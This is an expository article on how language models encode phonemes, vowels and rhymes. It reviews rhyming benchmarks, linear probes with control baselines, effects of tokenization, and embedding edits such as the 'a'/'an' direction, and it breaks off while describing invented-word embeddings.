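# How language models represent vowels and rhymes internally, and what happens when those representations are edited

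## How could a model trained on text know what words sound like?

Language models, including the large ones behind chatbots, are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Many of them learn from writing alone, without any recordings of speech. They don't receive spelling directly either, because a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks and replaces each chunk with its number in a fixed list. The word "clean" can arrive as a single integer, which doesn't show that the word contains an *ea* or ends in an *n*. Even so, these models write rhymed verse, and quite small ones can supply "keen" when asked for a rhyme with "clean".

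Researchers have tried to answer this question in two ways. One is to give models rhyming and pronunciation tests and count the right answers. The other is to search the numbers a model computes for information about a word's sound, then change those numbers to see how this affects the model's rhymes. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) took the second approach with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and found that swapping one vowel for another in those numbers changed the rhymes the model predicted. Both approaches use terms from phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages.

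### Phonemes, vowels and rhymes

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. "Bit" and "bet" differ in a single phoneme, the vowel. English has far more vowel phonemes than vowel letters, so linguists write them in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which gives each sound its own symbol, and put the symbols between slashes: "clean" is /klin/. (Some dictionaries add a length mark and print /kliːn/. Small differences like this become a nuisance when someone has to decide whether a model's transcription is right.)

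Vowels differ mostly in where the tongue is. The standard IPA vowel chart therefore has two axes, height (how close the tongue comes to the roof of the mouth) and backness (how far back it lies). Five vowels span most of the chart.

| Vowel | Height | Backness | English example |
|---|---|---|---|
| /i/ | high | front | clean, meet |
| /ɛ/ | lower middle | front | bet, met |
| /a/ | low | front | start of the vowel in "night" |
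| /o/ | upper middle | back | start of the vowel in "rose" |
| /u/ | high | back | blue, boot |

The tongue is lower for "met" than for "meet", but stays at the front of the mouth. The vowel of "bit", /ɪ/, lies between those two in height, so the chart also roughly shows which vowels are neighbours. In most American English, /o/ and /a/ occur mainly as the first half of a diphthong, a vowel that glides from one position to another, as in /roʊz/ for "rose" and /naɪt/ for "night".

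Two words form a perfect rhyme when they share their last stressed vowel and every sound after it. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) gives "night" and "kite" as an example and "cough" and "tough" as a counterexample, although the second pair is spelled more alike. An assonant rhyme needs only the shared vowel, as in "craze" and "page" or "clean" and "team".

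Researchers score a model's knowledge of pronunciation against pronouncing dictionaries. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers American English with 39 phonemes written in plain letters, so "cat" is K AE T. WikiPron is a collection of IPA transcriptions taken from Wiktionary; McLaughlin and colleagues used it with 44 common English phonemes. The two inventories do not match, and the "true" sounds of a word depend a little on which accent and notation the dictionary follows.

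### From "clean" to "keen", step by step

When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is given the prompt "Here are a few examples of words that rhyme with clean:", its tokenizer first turns the text into roughly a dozen tokens, drawn from a list of about 128,000. Common words usually get their own token. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces based on how often strings of letters occur in a large body of text. Liao and Shi stress that sound and syllable boundaries play no part in this.

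The model then uses each token number to look up a row in a table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a vector of 2,048 numbers learned during training, and it is the same for "clean" in every sentence. Information about how "clean" sounds on its own could already be in the embedding, or the later layers could add it.

There are sixteen layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position $i$ is

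$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i) + \text{mlp}(i).$$

The term "mlp" stands for a small network that works on one position at a time. The heads are attention heads, and they alone move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position $j$ (and the current one) a weight $a_{ij}$, the weights adding up to 1, and then copies over a transformed mixture of what it finds there:

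$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W x_j,$$

where the learned matrix $W$ determines which part of the information goes across.

The model predicts the rhyming word at the last position, which holds the colon. The colon's embedding contains nothing about "clean", so if the next word is to rhyme with "clean", some attention head has to put weight on that word's position and carry information about its sound, or at least its ending, to the colon. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the colon with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores $s_t$ into probabilities, $p(t) = e^{s_t} / \sum_u e^{s_u}$. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the most probable next token was "keen" for "clean" and "back" for "track".

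During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's parameters to give the token that came next a higher probability. This procedure includes no explicit instruction about sound, so the model can learn about sound only if doing so helps it predict text.

### The traces that sound leaves in writing

Text contains clues to how words sound. Much English spelling is regular enough that words with the same last letters tend to rhyme. Verse gives a more direct clue, because the end of one line narrows down the end of another. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) tested RhymeTagger, a program that collects pairs of words that occur together at line ends more often than chance would predict and learns from them which combinations of sounds count as rhymes. For English,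 a thousand lines of poetry trained it about as well as a million. RhymeTagger works with phonetic transcriptions, which a language model does not get, so the model's task is harder than this result suggests. But the model's training text also contains these recurring pairs, in far greater numbers.

The English indefinite article is a smaller clue. Writers put "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so the choice shows which kind of sound starts the next word. Puns work only if two words sound alike, so a joke that plays "check" against "Czech" is evidence that they do. Misspellings can also show how the standard word sounds. In *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) collected non-standard forms from informal writing, mostly on social media, and sorted them by what a reader must do to pronounce them. Nearly two thirds of the English examples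 fall into a type whose written form already shows the pronunciation, such as "luv", "tho" and "droppin". Dictionaries and encyclopedias also print many phonetic transcriptions right beside the words.

These extra clues matter because spelling alone would mislead a model. "Though" and "tough" both end in "ough" but do not rhyme. "Hour" takes "an" although it begins with a consonant letter, and "university" takes "a" although it begins with a vowel letter. *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) gives the example of the letter *o*, which stands for different vowels in "olive" and "rose". In all these cases, text that discusses or uses the word can correct what the letters suggest.

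A model trained on many examples of "tough" next to /tʌf/ might reproduce the transcription as a memorized fact, like the name of a capital city, without storing anything that links "tough" to "stuff". Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) base much of their argument in *Phun-Bench* on a difference in training text, where a word appears next to its written pronunciation far more often than next to an arbitrary string that happens to sound the same.

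### How well models rhyme and transcribe

*PhonologyBench* tested six models of its day on three tasks in English. In the rhyming task, each model gave five rhymes for each of about 300 words and was scored on the share found in an online rhyming dictionary. GPT-4 scored 69.1% on common words and 46.1% on rare ones, compared with 86.4% and 60.4% for two human annotators. Llama-2-13B scored 32.4% and 15.6%. The test was lenient, since the dictionary listed about 1,200 acceptable answers per word and included near-rhymes. For transcription into IPA, only an exact match counted. The best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, got 52.7% of frequent words right, ten points below a program built on a pronouncing dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet did much better on frequent words that the OpenAI tokenizer keeps whole (64.8%) than on those it splits (47.3%). Most of the models were weakest at counting the syllables in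 a sentence. GPT-4 was right 23.3% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 55.3% and a person 90%.

Those figures are now out of date, and a follow-up suggests that some of them were too low even for models of that generation. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *P-CoT*, gave the same tests to twelve models, first with the plain question and then with a prompt written as a lesson, in which a teacher defines the task and leads a student through worked examples. On common rhymes, GPT-4o's score rose from 73.0% to 86.0%, level with the human score, and the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 26.8% to 78.8%. The same examples without the dialogue barely changed either score. The models had not been retrained, so the score on the plain question must have greatly understated what Mistral-7B could do.

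Transcription also improved. Three ordinary examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on frequent words from 51.6% to 79.3%, and the teaching dialogue added only about three points more. A good part of the gain from the examples probably came from showing the model which notation to use, since scoring required an exact match.

Language models find it harder to recognise rhymes in a finished poem than to produce them. Plecháč and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to list the rhymes in 100 English poems. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when two lists of rhymes match and falls with every rhyme missed or wrongly added. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.88. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against the experts, well below RhymeTagger's 0.86. Many errors, across the languages tested, seem to come from judging rhymes by spelling.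 For example, the models missed "praise" and "days", and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" together because all four end in *e*.

Yue and colleagues chose Chinese for their tests because its characters reveal less about sound than alphabetic spelling does. The models they tested were generally better than people at stating how a character is pronounced, but had trouble using that knowledge. GPT-4o succeeded 83% of the time when asked for a sentence that rhymed with a given one on its last syllable, but 7% of the time when the last two syllables had to rhyme. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 97% and 85% on the same two tasks.

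In their homophone test, Yue and colleagues replaced the characters of a well-known idiom with others that sound the same and asked for the original. GPT-4o found it in 62% of cases. When they split the work into two separate tasks, spelling out the pronunciation and then naming the idiom from that pronunciation, the product of the two success rates was 94%. They conclude that these models have only weak direct links between words that sound alike, and get from one to the other through a written pronunciation. They add that this may not hold for languages with alphabets.

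More recent models transcribe better, at least where the spelling is standard. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026), a Japanese study, Gemini 3 Flash got under 1% of characters wrong, and 0.54% when it could reason first. Informal English is still a problem. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash was the best general-purpose model, but its phoneme error rate on non-standard spellings was 17.4% even with 27 examples in the prompt. A model with half a billion parameters, trained for the task, had an error rate of 14.3%. Strict verse forms are harder still. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Modern Greek, fewer than 4% of generated poems were valid. Adding a rule-based program that checked the sounds and sent failures back raised the figure to 73.1%.

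Loakman (2026), whose doctoral thesis *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Glean* covers topics from tongue twisters to puns, writes that models' understanding of sound-based language "remains weak" and attributes this mainly to training on spelling. That assessment seems fair for recognising rhymes in poems, and for double rhymes when models answer without reasoning. It fits single rhymes on common English words less well, since GPT-4o matched people on those when given a better prompt. The English rhyme scores also come from models of 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest systems may well do better.

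### Outputs, probes and edits

Behavioural evidence, meaning what a model outputs, shows what the model can do under a given prompt but not how it does it. Plecháč and colleagues attribute the models' poor scores to a lack of any phonetic representation, but the scores cannot establish this. A model might miss the rhyme between "praise" and "days" because it stores nothing about the two vowels, because it stores them but fails to use them on this task, or because it loses track of which words end which lines. Correct answers are just as ambiguous. "Keen" after "clean" could come from a stored vowel and consonant, from the shared final *n* together with some knowledge of which spellings go together, or from lists of rhymes in the training data.

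Probing tests a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. A researcher takes the vectors for a few thousand words, labels each word with its phonemes from a dictionary, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. For the phoneme /i/, a linear probe learns weights $w$ and a number $b$, and predicts that a word with vector $x$ contains /i/ when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero. If this works on words that weren't in the training data, the vowel can be worked out from the vectors. This information can be present even when the model answers wrongly. Liao and Shi found it was strongest in the middle layers of the models they probed, and infer that prompting may underestimate what models encode.

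Probe results can also be misleading. A flexible enough probe may learn the task itself, so careful studies train the same probe on random vectors for comparison. The probe may also be detecting spelling rather than sound, since words with /i/ often contain *ee* or *ea*. Finally, a probe can find vowel information that no later part of the model uses.

To test whether the model uses the vowel information that a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene by changing the vector while the model is running and observing the output. For example, the researcher could subtract the direction that the probe learned for /i/ from the embedding of "clean" and add the direction for /ɛ/. If the predicted rhymes shift from "keen" towards words like "men", then the model's rhyming depends on something that lies along those directions. Neither test scores nor probes can support that causal claim.

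A direction learned for the vowel /i/ may encode some spelling as well as sound. A large enough edit can also move a vector to a place where no real word's vector lies, and what the model does there may have little to do with how it handles ordinary words. So if an edit meant to replace one vowel with another also brings in a third, it is hard to tell whether the model stores its vowels in an overlapping way or the edit was too crude.

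## Can the sounds of a word be read from a model's internal vectors?

Researchers need a direction for each vowel in a model's vector space before they can swap one vowel for another. McLaughlin and colleagues got their directions from a probe on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which are the vectors the model looks up before any layer runs. The probe was right for about 96% of words, but how much that means depends on which words they scored.

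### A probe from embeddings to phonemes

McLaughlin and colleagues used only words that the tokenizer keeps whole, so each word had one embedding. Each word's label has 44 entries, one for each common English phoneme. An entry is 1 if the phoneme appears in the word's WikiPron transcription and 0 if it doesn't. The label for "clean", /klin/, has ones for /k/, /l/, /i/ and /n/ and zeros for the other 40 phonemes. Machine-learning researchers call such a label "multi-hot" because several entries can be 1 at once.

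The probe is a linear map from a word's embedding $x$, a vector of 2,048 numbers, to 44 scores, one for each phoneme. The score for phoneme $k$ is $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of the probe's weight matrix. The rows share no weights, so training the probe is much like training 44 separate yes-or-no classifiers on the same words.

Each row has 2,048 entries, as many as an embedding, so it also defines a direction in the embedding space. McLaughlin and colleagues use each of the 44 rows as the vector representing its phoneme in that space, or phoneme vector. Adding $c$ times the vector for /i/, $w_i$, to an embedding raises the probe's score for /i/ by $c\,\|w_i\|^2$, the largest increase possible for a step of that length. The same step changes the score for /ɛ/ by $c\,(w_i \cdot w_ɛ)$, which is zero only when the two vectors are perpendicular.

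This arithmetic describes the probe, and only edits can show whether Llama uses the direction. A row of the probe also differs from the average embedding of the words that contain /i/, because training fits the row to separate those words from the rest.

The labels record which phonemes occur in a word, but not their order or how often each occurs. "Cat", "act" and "tack" all contain /k/, /t/ and the vowel /æ/, so they have identical labels, though no two of them rhyme. Even a perfect score on this task would not show that the embedding stores a word's ending. The rhyming experiments used words with a single vowel sound, so it is at least clear which vowel has to match.

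Finding information about sounds in embeddings was not very surprising by 2025, because earlier work had found information about spelling there. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. It correctly spelled 31.8% of the tokens it had not been trained on when given embeddings from RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model, and none when given random vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to detect individual letters and reached an F1 score of 93.7 on the embeddings of GPT-J, against 48.4 on random ones. They attribute part of this to grammar, since about 85% of English adverbs contain a *y* but only 12% of words in general do. More recently, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied 16 newer models, including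 a 1B model from the Llama 3 family. About 70% of what their probes could read about letters from a word's own tokens was already in the embedding.

### How a linear probe can fit random vectors

McLaughlin and colleagues trained the same probe on a randomly generated embedding matrix, and it was right for 42% of words, even though random vectors contain no information about sound.

The 42% score must measure something stricter than single decisions, most likely the share of words whose whole set of phonemes is correct. "Clean" has four of the 44 phonemes, so a probe that always answered "absent" would get 40 of its 44 decisions correct, or 91%.

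A linear probe can reach such a score on random vectors because it has so many adjustable weights. For one phoneme and $N$ training words, a perfect fit means solving

$$w \cdot x_n + b = y_n \qquad (n = 1, \dots, N)$$

for the 2,048 entries of $w$ and the constant $b$. That is $N$ equations in 2,049 unknowns. With randomly scattered vectors and no more than 2,049 words, a solution exists whatever the labels $y_n$ are. They could be phonemes or coin flips.

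With more words than that, an exact solution generally doesn't exist, but the probe only has to put each score on the correct side of a threshold. A classical counting theorem implies that a probe of this size can perfectly reproduce a random split of 4,098 words into "yes" and "no" half of the time, but almost never with many more words. Rare phonemes are easier to fit, since only a few words have to end up on the "yes" side. McLaughlin and colleagues do not give the number of words they trained on, but a later analysis in the same paper uses 5,742. With a few thousand words, a probe could quite plausibly get a good share of them right without any information about sound.

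This kind of fit is useless for a new word, because the random vector for "keen" has no relation to the random vector for "clean". On words held out of training, the probe could do no better than guess, and no single set of phonemes is correct for close to 42% of English words. McLaughlin and colleagues do not say whether they held out any words, but the 42% suggests that their score includes words from the training set, unless they gave credit for partly correct sets. If the score does include them, the 96% shows how well a linear map can fit the words it was given, and the accuracy on new words is unknown and probably lower.

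The probe still scored 54 points higher on Llama's embeddings (96%) than on random vectors (42%). Assuming both runs used the same words and labels, something in the embeddings must account for the difference.

Holding out words at random would not be quite enough either, because a probe could learn the answer for one form of a word and reuse it for another. "Clean", "cleaned" and "cleaning" probably have similar embeddings, and "cleaned" contains every phoneme of "clean". Itzhak and Levy measured this effect for spelling. When they removed each test token's closest neighbours and all tokens with the same dictionary form from the training set, exact spellings for RoBERTa-Large fell from 31.8% to 17.7%. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split, a precaution that a phoneme probe also needs.

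Whether the test words were held out also matters for the phoneme vectors. If the probe partly memorized its training words, each row combines a direction shared by many words with that phoneme and adjustments that happen to fit particular words. Such a row could still be used for editing, but it would be a noisier direction.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random embeddings are one kind of baseline. They keep the real labels and replace the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the reverse, keeping the model's vectors and replacing the labels. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these labels by memorizing them word by word. They then define

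$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tried this on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned almost any labelling. Liao and Shi cite this work when explaining why they use linear probes.

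McLaughlin and colleagues do not report a control task for the Llama probe. Such a task would give each word the phonemes of another word chosen at random, then retrain the probe on the real embeddings. This would test whether Llama's vectors are simply easier to memorize from, which random embeddings can't test. Vectors do differ in this respect. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, meaning a larger gap between real and control accuracy (31.4 points against 26.0).

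Ease of memorizing probably doesn't explain much of the 54-point gap for Llama. Randomly scattered vectors are about the easiest kind to memorize from, and an untrained version of ELMo had lower selectivity than either of the trained layers. But this is only a guess, because the size of the numbers in the vectors and the length of training also affect how much a probe memorizes.

Control tasks and held-out words address much the same problem. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can score above chance on the control task only for words in its training data. ELMo gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the same word can appear in both the training and the test data. An embedding probe gets only one vector per word, so holding out the test words automatically reduces its control accuracy to chance, and selectivity adds little.

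*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for linguistic tasks, because the best model for a control task simply memorizes the tags of words it has seen and guesses the most common tag for the rest. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that needs many parameters or examples to do well gets a worse score.

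Selectivity is still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the way to interpret a high probe score. Some recent studies of sound combine several checks. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) tests its probes on held-out characters and also trains them on shuffled labels. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an", has a separate test set of exceptions.

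Besides testing on held-out words, Acharya and colleagues compare each probe with the best guess possible from crude facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it. This stricter baseline ruled out some apparent findings. For example, a probe at the end of a sentence that merely mentioned a word predicted the word's last letter better than always guessing the most common answer, but no better than the stricter baseline. The equivalent baseline for phonemes would be a guess based on spelling.

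### Reading rhymes and syllables from later layers

Liao and Shi trained their probes on 80% of the examples, tested them on the held-out 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their six main models range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to two Llama models with 8 billion each. Each probe uses the vector at the last token of the input, taken from the embedding layer or one of five later depths. Using the last token let them include words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, which the Llama embedding probe left out.

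The rhyme task uses 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't. The two words in a rhyming pair never share their last three letters, which rules out pairs like "nation" and "station". A logistic regression, a linear probe with a yes-or-no output, predicts whether each pair rhymes. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rhyme accuracy (%) by depth | 0% (embedding) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
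|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| GPT-neo-2.7B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v3 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.4 | 80.7 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.5 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Random vectors | 48.8 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

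Probes trained on random vectors score near 50% here, as expected with new test pairs. Liao and Shi also trained probes on random labels, for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1, and again got chance accuracy. With 320 training pairs and 768 numbers per vector in GPT-2 (4,096 in Llama-3.1), a linear probe can fit practically any labelling of its training data. Their conclusion that the probes lack the capacity to memorize arbitrary labels therefore can't be right for the rhyme task. The control does show that memorized labels don't help the probe classify new pairs, which is enough to support their results.

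The first column of the table shows accuracy at the embedding layer, where no attention head has run yet, so the vector at the last token contains nothing about the first word of the pair. Yet the probe on Llama-3.1 was right 72.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The words in the rhyming pairs must differ from those in the other pairs in some way that the probe can detect, perhaps because the same few words recur or because the spelling rule favours unusual endings. This difference may also explain part of the accuracy at later layers. The rise from 72.5% to 79.8% is therefore better evidence that the model has compared two sounds than the gap between 79.8% and 50%. For Mistral the rise is larger, from 64.5% to 80.8%.

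The other two tasks use 2,000 common words. One is to predict the number of syllables, and the other is to predict the phonemes in order, which the Llama embedding probe did not attempt. For both, Liao and Shi use ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, and score it with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On syllables, Llama-3.1's score rose from 0.177 at the embedding layer to 0.713 a fifth of the way through the layers. On phonemes, it rose from 0.052 to 0.330 at the same depth and peaked at 0.394, the highest of the six models. Random vectors scored about zero or below on both.

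The phoneme scores are hard to interpret because of how the task codes its labels. Each of the 39 phonemes has a number, and the regression predicts the number in each of eight slots, with 0 for an empty slot. The numbering is arbitrary, but a linear fit treats phoneme 12 as more like phoneme 13 than like phoneme 30, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors lack phoneme information. A probe can also score better just by detecting word length, since short words leave the later slots empty. Liao and Shi acknowledge that predicting a sequence of symbols would suit the task better, and say they kept the probe simple so that it would not learn the task itself.

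This also helps explain why the phoneme score can be near zero at the embedding layer despite the 96% from the smaller Llama. The two probes predict different things, and when a word is split into several tokens, the last token's embedding covers only the last piece. The penalty on large weights may also lower scores most at the embedding layer, because embeddings tend to contain smaller numbers than the vectors of later layers.

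### What happens when the tokenizer splits a word

Liao and Shi argue that tokenization harms a model's representation of sound when a token is so coarse that it hides the letters inside it, or when token boundaries cut across syllables.

To test the effect of coarse tokenization, they put slashes between the letters of each word, so that "boy" became b/o/y and each letter was a separate token. Rhyme accuracy rose for every model at most depths. GPT-2's best result rose from 66.2% to 79.1%, and Llama-3.1's from 79.8% to 85.1%. Commas and dots worked about as well as slashes. ByT5-base, a 580-million-parameter model that always processes text byte by byte, reached 81.0% without separators, about the same as the Llama models without them.

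However, slashes give the model the spelling directly. The gain shows that access to the letters helps a model tell whether two words rhyme, but it doesn't show how much of the missing information was about sound. Slashes did not reliably help when Liao and Shi prompted models for an answer instead of probing them.

For syllables they devised a measure called the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word with $n + 1$ letters has $n$ gaps where a break could fall. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the tokenizer breaks the word at gap $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_i$ do the same for syllables. Then

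$$\text{STAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |b_i - c_i|.$$

"Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, but the Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into "mus" and "ical". The two divisions differ at three of the six gaps between letters, so the STAD is 0.5.

The comparison used 1,000 aligned words (STAD of 0) and 1,000 misaligned words (STAD above 0.25) for each model. Llama-3.1's syllable score at 40% depth was 0.939 on the aligned words and 0.789 on the misaligned ones. Its phoneme scores at 60% depth were closer, at 0.387 for aligned words and 0.349 for misaligned ones. GPT-2 had a wider phoneme gap, with 0.232 against 0.146 at 40% depth, while BERT and Mistral showed no clear pattern on phonemes.

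The syllable result is weaker than it looks. A STAD of 0 means that a word's tokens are its syllables, so a probe could get every aligned word right by counting tokens, without any information about sound. BERT's score of 0.999 on aligned words at the embedding layer, where the vectors include a token's position in the input, seems to come from this shortcut. The phoneme task has no such exact shortcut, so its scores are better evidence that poorly placed breaks do harm, though the effect there is modest. Liao and Shi describe most of their analysis as correlational. They also found that misaligned words have more relatives in other languages ("musical" has *muzikál* in Czech and *musikaali* in Finnish), and suggest that the variety of spellings leads tokenizers to break these words in odd places.

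Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult, so they used further training instead. They marked at most two words in each of 3,000 ordinary questions and put the IPA transcriptions of those words at the start of the answers. They added 200 questions on rhymes, 500 on syllables and 500 on phonemes, all answered by reasoning from the transcription. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this mixture with low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a model. This took under five hours of GPU time. The new model did better on all three sound tasks, tested on words that were not in this training data. Its score fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

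The added matrices affect only the attention heads, and the tokenizer splits words as before. Models were still considerably better at transcribing words and counting their syllables when the tokens matched the syllables. The training examples teach the model to write out a word's transcription and then reason from the written symbols, so better answers don't necessarily mean that the word's own vectors contain more information about its sound.

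## Do those vectors encode sound or only spelling?

A probe could find phonemes in a word's vector just by detecting its letters, because English spelling predicts pronunciation well. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) puts English spelling at roughly 80% regular, a figure that goes back to Venezky in 1970. Embeddings contain a good deal of information about letters, so a probe that learned to detect *m* would almost always be right about /m/. McLaughlin and colleagues trained their phoneme probe on ordinary English words, so letters may account for part of its 96% score.

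A model that has never processed speech can encode sound only in a limited sense. Its vectors for words that sound alike would have something in common, regardless of spelling, and the model would use it in any task that depends on pronunciation.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* argues that LLaVA, a model trained on text and images, has no stage at which it encodes sounds. LLaVA produces its output in tokens cut according to letter statistics, so on this view, when a wrong answer sounds like the right one, it is only because the two share letters. But a tokenizer determines only a model's input and output. It is easier to test what the model stores in between with words whose spelling misleads, or in a writing system that reveals little about sound.

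### How far letters give away a vowel

Consonant letters indicate pronunciation far more reliably than vowel letters do. *Orthography-phonology consistency in English* gives the example of "pint", in which *p*, *n* and *t* stand for /p/, /n/ and /t/ with a probability of 1.00, but *i* stands for /aɪ/ with a probability of only 0.49. An accurate vowel probe therefore needs more information than single letters provide.

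A probe may not need much more than spelling to score well. The ending *-int* stands for /ɪnt/ with a probability of 0.91 and for /aɪnt/ with 0.04. A probe that detected whole spelled endings would get "mint" and "tint" right and "pint" wrong, and its average score would be close to that of a probe that detected the vowel itself. The difference would show only if someone scored words like "pint" separately.

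Liao and Shi partly controlled for spelling in their rhyme test by choosing rhyming pairs with different last letters. But rhyming words still tend to share some letters, such as the *t* in "night" and "kite", and that alone could raise a probe's accuracy somewhat above chance.

### Words whose spelling suggests the wrong article

The choice between "a" and "an" gives a cleaner test, because it depends on the first sound of the next word and a few dozen common words have a misleading first letter. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this distinction in the embeddings of three small models. (An allomorph is one of the forms that a word or ending takes depending on its surroundings, as "an" is of "a".)

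One test used a linear classifier trained to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. The training set included only words whose first letter and first sound are both vowels or both consonants, such as "apple" and "banana". All words on which letter and sound disagree, including "hour", "honor", "unique" and "university", were held out. A classifier that had learned only about first letters would get all of these wrong.

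| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training words | 8,934 | 8,915 | 9,873 |
| Exceptions classified correctly | 41 of 41 | 39 of 41 | 49 of 50 |
| New linear classifier after removing **d** | 40.8% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| The same with shuffled labels (chance) | 61.2% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| Neural-network probe on exceptions, after removing **d** | 54.2% | 54.2% | 48.6% |

Qwen's errors included "heir" and "honors". The classifier could not have learned the answer for "honors" from "honor", because the training data contained none of the exceptions.

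The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction that Kim and Lee call **d**. They then removed this direction from every embedding,

$$E' = E - (E\mathbf{d})\mathbf{d}^\top,$$

and trained a new classifier on what was left. It did no better than chance. Kim and Lee conclude that the models encode the distinction along a single direction.

The linear scores in the table are below chance, probably because Kim and Lee fitted **d** on all the training words before splitting them for cross-validation (training on some parts and testing on the rest). Removing **d** roughly cancels the difference between the two groups over the whole set, so any difference that remains in four fifths of the words tends to be reversed in the last fifth. The new classifier learns the difference from the four fifths and therefore tends to misclassify the rest.

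The neural-network probe is better evidence because the exceptions played no part in fitting **d**. Its scores are averages over the two groups, so 50% is chance. The probe should have scored close to zero if the leftover vectors still contained the first letter, which is misleading for every exception, and close to 100% if they still contained the sound. It did neither, so removing **d** seems to have taken out both kinds of information. This is surprising given how much other studies have recovered about letters from embeddings.

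**d** may not encode sound. Kim and Lee took their labels from up to 500,000 Wikipedia articles rather than a pronouncing dictionary. They labelled a word as starting with a vowel sound if at least 95% of its occurrences after an indefinite article followed "an". So **d** separates words that follow "an" from words that follow "a". A model could put "hour" on the "an" side because "an hour" is common in its training text, without storing anything that links "hour" to its homophone "our". The exceptions rule out an explanation by first letters, but **d** could still encode only which article a word takes.

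**d** also carries no information about which vowel a word starts with. "Apple", "ordinary" and "hour" start with three different vowels, and all lie on the same side.

### Invented words with a chosen amount of **d**

Kim and Lee made up embeddings to test whether the models use **d**. They adapted the method from Jean Berko's 1958 study in the psychology of language. Berko showed that English speakers can give the plural of a made-up word such as "wug", which they cannot have memorized.

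For each model they drew 500 random vectors $z$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real words. They removed the component along **d** and put back an amount $\alpha$ of their own choosing:

$$\tilde z = z - (z^\top \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad z(\alpha) = \tilde z + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

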